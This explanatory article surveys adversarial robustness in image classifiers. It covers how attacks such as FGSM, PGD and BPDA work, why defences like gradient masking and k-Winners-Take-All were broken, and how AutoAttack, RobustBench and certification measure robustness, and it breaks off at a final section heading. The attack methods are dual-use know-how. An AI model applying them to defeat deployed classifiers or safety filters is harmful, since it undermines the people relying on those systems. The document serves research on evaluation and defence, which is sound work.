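# How hard adversarial robustness is to achieve, and what determines the difficulty

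## What adversarial robustness is and how adversarial training works

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Since at least 2004, spammers had been getting past simple email filters by padding their messages with innocent words. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep neural networks, then the best image classifiers available, misclassified pictures after changes that people could hardly see. Many researchers had hoped that more flexible models like these would be harder to fool. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training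 run. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, on the scale that the network GoogLeNet uses internally. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures, reports that the network was 57.7% confident in "panda" before the change and 99.3% confident in "gibbon" after it. The two pictures look the same to a person. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), an ordinary 8-bit PNG file cannot store a change this small.

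### Threat models and the two accuracies

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may change an image without limit, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers loosely call each of these numbers a pixel. The usual threat model lets the attacker change every one of them by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. This limit is called the perturbation radius, written ε.

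A cap on the largest change to any single pixel is a cap in the ℓ∞ norm. The main alternative is to cap the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. The usual model also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, concedes that neither norm perfectly models human perception. But both make the attacker's power explicit and repeatable.

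Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) follows the standard definition of true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. A single change that causes a mistake is enough for an image to count as an error. The share of images that fail this test is the robust error, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits into clean error and boundary error. Clean error comes from images that the model gets wrong even when they are unaltered. Boundary error comes from images that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface at which its answer switches.

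Researchers can't test every possible change to an image, so they run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the classifier wrong, and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss changes that would cause errors. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, combines four attacks.

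### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda by way of a much simpler model. Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be +1 or −1. An attacker who wants to turn a cat into a dog lowers each pixel whose weight is +1 by 8/255 and raises each pixel whose weight is −1 by the same amount. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the score falls by

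3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96

although no pixel has moved by more than about 0.03. For any linear score the worst ℓ∞ change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while ε stays where it was.

Shifting the score by 96 changes the classifier's answer only if the clean image's score is within 96 of zero. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, clean scores would have a standard deviation of only about 14, and the attack would change practically every answer. Real pixels are correlated, so the actual spread depends on the weights. In either case, random noise is far weaker than the attack. Moving each pixel by 8/255 in a random direction typically shifts the score by less than 2, because the contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the attack's effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten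 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits attacked at a radius of 0.25. Digits are nearly black and white, so they tolerate a larger ε than photographs do.

They went on to argue that deep networks share the problem, since designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to lower) with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, this one step made a deep network err 89.4% of the time. The attack's success does not prove the explanation, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that many distinct linear pieces of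 the network separate an image from its adversarial version, with more of them along FGSM directions than along random ones. The sum above explains how a tiny budget can have a large effect, but it does not fully describe a deep network under attack.

### The training objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in place of each image the worst version of it that the attacker could make:

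choose the weights θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If training brings the objective close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the network, whatever method an attacker uses. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an ℓ∞ limit, the method works as follows.

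1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keep only its sign, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

A two-pixel image can show how this works. In this example, the pixels have values of 100 and 150 on the usual 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 4. If the pixels change by a and b respectively, the network's margin (its score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one) is 10 − a + b − ab/4. The clean image therefore has a margin of 10. A negative margin means the network's answer is wrong, and the loss rises as the margin falls.

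| Step | Change (a, b) before projection | Change after projection | Pixel values | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | (−3, +5) | 97, 155 | 21.75 |
| 1 | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | 101, 151 | 9.75 |
| 2 | (+5, −3) | (+5, −3) | 105, 147 | 5.75 |
| 3 | (+9, +1) | (+8, +1) | 108, 151 | 1 |
| 4 | (+12, +5) | (+8, +5) | 108, 155 | −3 |
| 5 | (+12, +9) | (+8, +8) | 108, 158 | −6 |

For the first two steps, the attack follows the gradient by raising the first pixel and lowering the second. Once the first pixel has risen by more than 4, the effect of the second pixel reverses, and the attack starts raising it instead. The attack can change direction because it recomputes the gradient at each step, which takes extra computation. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, and would jump straight to (+8, −8), where the margin is 10, the same as before the attack.

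The corner (−8, −8) also has a margin of −6, so two runs from different random starts can finish far apart with the same margin. Mądry and colleagues saw much the same in real networks when they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of test images. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured from this that PGD does about as much harm as any attack that relies on gradients, but they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

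Adversarial training runs PGD on every image in a batch, using the network's current weights, and then updates the weights as though the attacked images were the data. The attack is run afresh each time an image recurs, because the network has changed. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient computed at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks, because their functions have kinks and the attacks only approximate the worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Robustness also depends heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Mądry's team trained with FGSM at a large radius, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

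### The first CIFAR-10 result

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common image architecture, with seven PGD steps of size 2 at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Using the split above, the 54.2% robust error under the 20-step attack consisted of 12.7 points of clean error and 41.5 points from images it classified correctly but that lay too close to the boundary. When the attacker had no access to the network and computed the changes on a separately trained copy, accuracy under the 7-step attack was 64.2%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST's handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, their network was 89.3% accurate under the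 strongest attack they tried.

They also varied the size of the network. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits well assigned every image the same label when trained with PGD. They attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the data points, while a robust one must separate the boxes of radius ε around them, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

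The adversarial training recipe has changed little. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still trains on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. The gap in robustness between ordinary and adversarial training also remains large. In experiments from October 2026, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports 83.46% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack for an ordinary network, compared with 73.87% and 36.09% for the same architecture after PGD training. Both PGD-trained results are well below what Mądry and colleagues obtained on the same dataset in 2017, but they used a different network and test, and robust accuracy depends on the experimental setup as well as the task.

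### TRADES

Mądry's objective looks only at attacked images. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss, TRADES, that keeps clean accuracy and robustness apart and lets the experimenter weigh one against the other:

L(f(x), y) + β · [ the maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term compares the network's output on the clean image with the label, and the second compares that output with the network's output on an attacked version x′, without using the label. For the second comparison, most researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Raising β (Zhang and colleagues write it 1/λ) pushes the decision boundary away from the data but makes the network fit clean images somewhat less well. The inner search again uses PGD. At x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD would never leave the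 clean image if it started there. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny random perturbation first.

With a modest network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same increase in β lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by about four and a half points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller probably because MNIST is the easier task. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with β = 6, they reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under the 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's released model. Both models used the same images, radius and type of network, so most of the gain in robust accuracy must come from the change of loss, unless the attack missed many more errors on the TRADES network.

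### What a training step costs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured computation in units of one forward pass, which turns an image into an answer. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass that computes the gradients. A PGD step takes about 2, because its backward pass needs less computation when it finds gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten PGD steps therefore take 20 units. TRADES needs one more forward pass to get the output on the clean image, and updating the weights on the clean and attacked images together takes 6 units. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

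The attack accounts for nearly all of the extra computation in adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, with ten attack steps, the TRADES loss adds only about 8% to the computation that plain adversarial training requires. Researchers who need to save computation therefore use fewer attack steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* reduces the number to two on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a single-step method that outscored two multi-step methods on a 10-step PGD test with roughly a tenth of their computation, so FGSM's early failure does not mean that every single-step method fails.

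### What "hard" can mean

Robustness might be computationally hard, but the task itself may also rule it out. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε, labelled alternately negative and positive, and an attacker can move any point by up to ε. A classifier that knows the stripes makes no errors on clean points, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. No classifier does better under attack, so the optimal robust error of this problem is 50%. More data or a bigger network would not lower it, and it would fall only if the attacker were limited to smaller changes.

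In other problems, a good robust classifier exists but is hard to obtain. It may require many more training examples than an ordinary classifier, a larger network (as with Mądry's digits), or more computation than anyone has. Zhao cites theoretical learning problems in which an ordinary classifier can be learned efficiently and the data suffice in principle to identify a robust one, but no efficient algorithm in a broad family (those that learn from estimated averages over the data) can find it.

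Robust models can also lose a serious amount of clean accuracy, even when their robust accuracy is respectable. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, no robust model matched the clean accuracy of its ordinary counterpart, and the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures matched directly. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, some robust models matched or beat the ordinary reference model, so at least part of the loss depends on the threat model.

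### An accounting of robust error

A single robust accuracy mixes most of these difficulties together. The following identity pulls them apart:

measured robust error = optimal robust error + shortfall of the model class + shortfall from limited data + shortfall of training − errors the attack missed

Measured robust error can be broken down by comparing the true robust error of four classifiers. The first is the best classifier of any kind. Its error is the intrinsic part of the difficulty, fixed by the task and the threat model. The second is the best network that the chosen architecture can express. It may do worse than the first, and the difference is the shortfall of the model class. The third is the network of that architecture that best fits the attacked training images. How much worse it does than the second on new images is the shortfall from limited data. The fourth is the network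 that training actually produces, and the difference between its error and the third's is the shortfall of training. This difference can be negative, since a run that stops early sometimes generalises better than a perfect fit would. The measured error is the trained network's true error minus the errors that the attack failed to find, apart from sampling noise of about half a percentage point on a 10,000-image test set.

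The scheme adapts a standard one. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) breaks a model's ordinary risk down into the lowest possible risk plus errors of approximation, generalisation and optimisation. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) does the same for risk under attack, with terms for approximation and generalisation. The subtracted term has no counterpart in the ordinary case, where checking an answer requires no search. The terms also interact, since a larger network reduces the shortfall of the model class but may need more data before the benefit appears.

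Mądry's robust error of 54.2% is an example of how much the terms can matter. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 44% for that work on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, so the original 20-step attack missed about two points of error. The TRADES comparison suggests that about nine points came from the training objective. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack with a much larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic images. If AutoAttack missed few errors on their network, the optimal robust error on CIFAR-10 at this radius is at most about 26%, and at least 28 of the original 54 points were avoidable.

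## How robust accuracy is measured and how far it can be trusted

Bartoldson's result on CIFAR-10 is only as reliable as AutoAttack, because a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designers would have to show that no attack can work.

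Computing the true robust accuracy is impractical for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers instead estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network, and how far the estimate exceeds the true value depends on the attack. Weak attacks have misled researchers many times.

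### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which can become uninformative without the network becoming any harder to fool. This is called gradient masking. The simplest way to cause it is to multiply the network's scores by a large constant. Suppose a two-class network scores "cat" 2 points above "dog". It then gives "dog" a probability of about 12%, and the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is proportional to that probability. Multiplying both scores by 100 increases the lead to 200 and reduces the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD stays where it started. The rescaled network still gives the same answer as the original on every image, so the same adversarial examples fool both.

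*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. PGD, a gradient attack, lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67% when run on the cross-entropy loss, while other attacks lowered it to about 41%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD effective.

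Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

Some of the seven defences included a step with no useful derivative. For example, rounding pixel values to a few levels makes the output flat between levels, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as though the step were a smooth function with similar outputs. For rounding, that function can just return its input. Each gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Against defences that randomly altered the image or the network,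 they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Against defences that ran a long optimisation loop before classifying, they rewrote their search in terms of other variables to avoid computing a gradient through the loop.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute his team's claims about it.

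They also listed five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling within ε finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

In each case, an attacker with more power or information does no better than a weaker one, so the search must be failing. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the search is working. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because some defences mask gradients without showing the listed signs.

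### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences came from three leading conferences and almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. But it shows that neither peer review nor the designers' own adaptive tests could be relied on to catch an inflated score.

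One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. At each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, so the loss jumps between flat stretches, and the gradient at any point describes only the stretch around it. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original test's 40, but the loss fluctuated without reliably moving in the attacker's favour. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the added defence.

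In another case the search worked but had the wrong goal. The defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and measuring how the network's scores changed. PGD's examples stood out because PGD makes the network extremely confident in its wrong answer. The designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and searched for a change to the original image that would give it the same scores. With a further adjustment for the noise, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

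Both attacks used well-known tools, but neither would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits how far anyone can trust a standard test.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, trying each only on the images where the previous ones failed, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

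The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size, so APGD adjusts it automatically. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The second attack uses the same search with a different loss:

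−(score of the right class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so rescaling does not change the loss or its slope. AutoAttack uses a close variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. It uses the gradients of the raw scores, which sometimes remain usable when the gradient of the loss does not. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

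Croce and Hein's results on four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough to measure robust accuracy. All figures are percentages, measured at a radius of about 8/255. The "level sets" network is the one whose scores were too large for PGD to work well.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
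| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on Mądry's network. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack lowered accuracy the most. AutoAttack gives a lower robust accuracy than any of its component attacks alone because they succeed on partly different images.

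AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the figures differed by 0.03 points. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, on the k-Winners-Take-All network with 30 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

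### RobustBench's admission rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks, so it excludes designs on which AutoAttack is known to be unreliable. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output each time it sees the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues accept that some excluded features, such as randomness, can help make a network robust, but they know of no standard attack that measures such networks well.

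Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained network, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. A warning appears if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of masking. If another attack lowers the accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the result in a separate column for best known robust accuracy.

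In April 2026, that column differed from AutoAttack's figure by more than one percentage point for only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. One was k-Winners-Take-All, and two used a method called MeanSparse. The fourth was built on top of an existing robust network, and its score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when an attacker computed the image changes on the underlying network and transferred them. The low count is encouraging, but the two columns also match for any network on which nobody has tried a tailored attack.

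### Why the training loss is a poor guide for attackers

An attack that searches perfectly can still miss adversarial examples if it maximises the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to the use of cross-entropy. Classification error is either 0 or 1, so it gives no useful gradient. Training instead minimises a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, that is never smaller than the error, and lowering this upper bound limits how large the error can be. An attacker wants to raise the error, but raising an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee that the error itself rises.

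In a ten-class version of their example, an attacker can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the right class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. At the second, it gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, so it is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first point, where the network is unsure but correct, and misses the error at the second.

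Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). For each wrong class, it searches for the change to the input that most increases that class's score relative to the right one, and it keeps the best result. If the true maximum of this difference is above zero, an adversarial example exists, and otherwise none does. In practice, the search uses gradients on a complicated function and may miss the maximum, so a failed BETA attack, like a failed PGD attack, doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

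The choice of loss matters more in papers that test with PGD alone than in those that use AutoAttack. On a small network trained with PGD, accuracy was 45.91% under a 40-step PGD attack and 43.64% under BETA with only 10 steps. On nine leading RobustBench networks, however, accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under 30 steps of BETA than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack already includes an attack that compares scores directly, so the flaw in cross-entropy has little effect on its results.

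The same flaw could also weaken adversarial training, which learns from whatever examples the attack finds. Robey and colleagues trained one network on 10-step BETA examples and another on 10-step PGD examples. At their peaks, the two had nearly equal robust accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. By the end of training, the PGD network had fallen to 42.62% and the BETA network only to 44.12%. The better attack loss reduced the late decline in robust accuracy but did not raise the peak, and it required a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes.

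### Measuring more than one radius

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. Researchers can use the sizes of these changes to plot the share of images that survive at every radius. A single robust accuracy of 50% at 8/255 does not show whether the other half of the images fail at 7/255 or at 1/255. Each change the attack finds is at least as large as the true minimum, so the whole curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

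In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several attacks of this kind and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image. They measure compute in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the network. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries to whichever attack most improves the curve per query, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combination on 17 robust networks and tested it on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

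Scionis and colleagues scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best curve their whole pool of attacks could produce, with 100% for a perfect match. With 12,000 queries, the new ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test networks under ℓ∞ limits and on 12 under ℓ2 limits. The differences were less than one point on this scale for every network under ℓ∞, and the largest under ℓ2 was almost five points. The comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues set the standard with their own pool of attacks and had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from tests at ten radii. These results are therefore further evidence that, for the usual ℓ∞ test, AutoAttack is close to the best that current attacks can do.

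The ranking of defences also depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of networks whose order reversed beyond the standard radius. Rankings at a single radius can therefore mislead, though under ℓ∞ a slightly larger ε is unlikely to displace the usual leader.

### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) shows how an apparent record in robust accuracy can be an artifact of the test. It adds a simple operation to a network that has already been adversarially trained. Each channel inside the network produces many values, which measure how strongly some pattern appears in different parts of the image. The method computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and the operation replaces any value within a chosen number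 of standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label but can help an attacker.

The operation is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues recognised that this would interfere with training, so they added the operation afterwards. But a zero gradient interferes with an attack in the same way. The network still has gradients through the values outside the flat region, so it meets RobustBench's rules, and the leaderboard shows no warning for it.

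On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28% for the modified version of Bartoldson's network and 73.71% for the original. RobustBench now also lists results from APGD combined with BPDA, which gives the attacker a usable gradient through the flat region. The third row below comes from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Dataset and original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
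|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains vanished, and the modified networks scored slightly below the originals. The first and third fell short by only about half a point, which is too little to show that the operation does harm. Amini and colleagues also reported gains of about two and a half points on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 limit. They tested the same operation with AutoAttack there too, so these gains need the same adaptive test before anyone relies on them.

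In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still cited the uncorrected figure of 75.28% when it named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The best known results put Bartoldson's unmodified network first, at 73.71%. In April 2026, the newest entries on that leaderboard still dated from 2024.

### Certification

Certification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. A verifier tries to prove that no allowed change to an image can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe. An image may still be safe if the proof fails. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a network's certified accuracy can never exceed its accuracy under AutoAttack.

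Bound propagation methods replace each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it. The verifier passes these ranges through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class, no attack within these ranges can make the network misclassify the image.

The ranges are often too wide because they are computed separately for each unit, even though the units' values can depend on each other. Suppose a pixel x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, two units a and b both copy it, and the right class leads by 0.1 + a − b. Since a and b are always equal, the lead is always 0.1. A verifier that tracks only the ranges has to allow for a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 at once, which would give a lead of −0.1, so it cannot certify this safe image. These errors build up from layer to layer.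 Researchers can reduce them by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn.

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. It classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the original image changes the mixture of noisy copies only slightly, so an answer with a large majority cannot lose it. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the same label to a share p of the copies, the answer is safe against every change with an ℓ2 length below

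σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 93.3%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.5 and the radius is 0.75. Since p has to be estimated from a sample, the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. It also applies only to the voting procedure and not to the network on its own.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports noise-based certificates for 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and for 12.5% at a radius of 2.0. These figures are hard to compare with the ℓ∞ results. If an attacker changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A certificate at 2.0 therefore covers every change allowed by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but one at 0.75 does not.

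Another approach limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. Dividing the right class's lead by that limit gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the classification. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier network of this type with certified accuracies of 64.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. The larger radius is about 0.42, a quarter of the radius needed to cover the full ℓ∞ threat model.

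### The gap between proof and attack

RobustBench lists both a certified accuracy, which is a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, and an AutoAttack result for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that its designers trained for certification. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy on the test images lies between these figures, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.4 points. Croce and Hein mention a similar case on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the proof gave 93.32% and AutoAttack 93.96%, so the overestimate was at most 0.64 points.

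However, certified training makes a network unusually easy to analyse, and may also make it easier to attack efficiently. It can also reduce accuracy on clean images, of which the five-layer network classifies only 44.73% correctly. RobustBench lists no certified accuracy for Bartoldson's far larger network. Croce and colleagues warn that the robust accuracy that can be proven is often well below the true figure, especially for networks not trained for certification.

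The best attacked accuracy, 73.71%, is about 41 points above the five-layer network's certified 32.24%. The two figures belong to different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same network's robust accuracy, and most of the gap could come from the larger network being better. The certified figure is from 2020, and later methods may have improved on it. Research on certified training still uses small networks at this radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, tests one with seven layers.

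Apart from sampling error, the 2020 proof guarantees only that the optimal robust error on CIFAR-10 is no higher than about 68%. Bartoldson's result gives a much lower limit of 26%, but it depends on trusting AutoAttack on a network that nobody has certified. There is good reason to trust it, because attacks with different objectives agree closely on adversarially trained networks. Croce and colleagues found that the best two attacks on Mądry's network differed by only 0.03 points. But most of these attacks follow gradients, and comparing them would not reveal a weakness they all share.

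## The best robustness a task allows in theory

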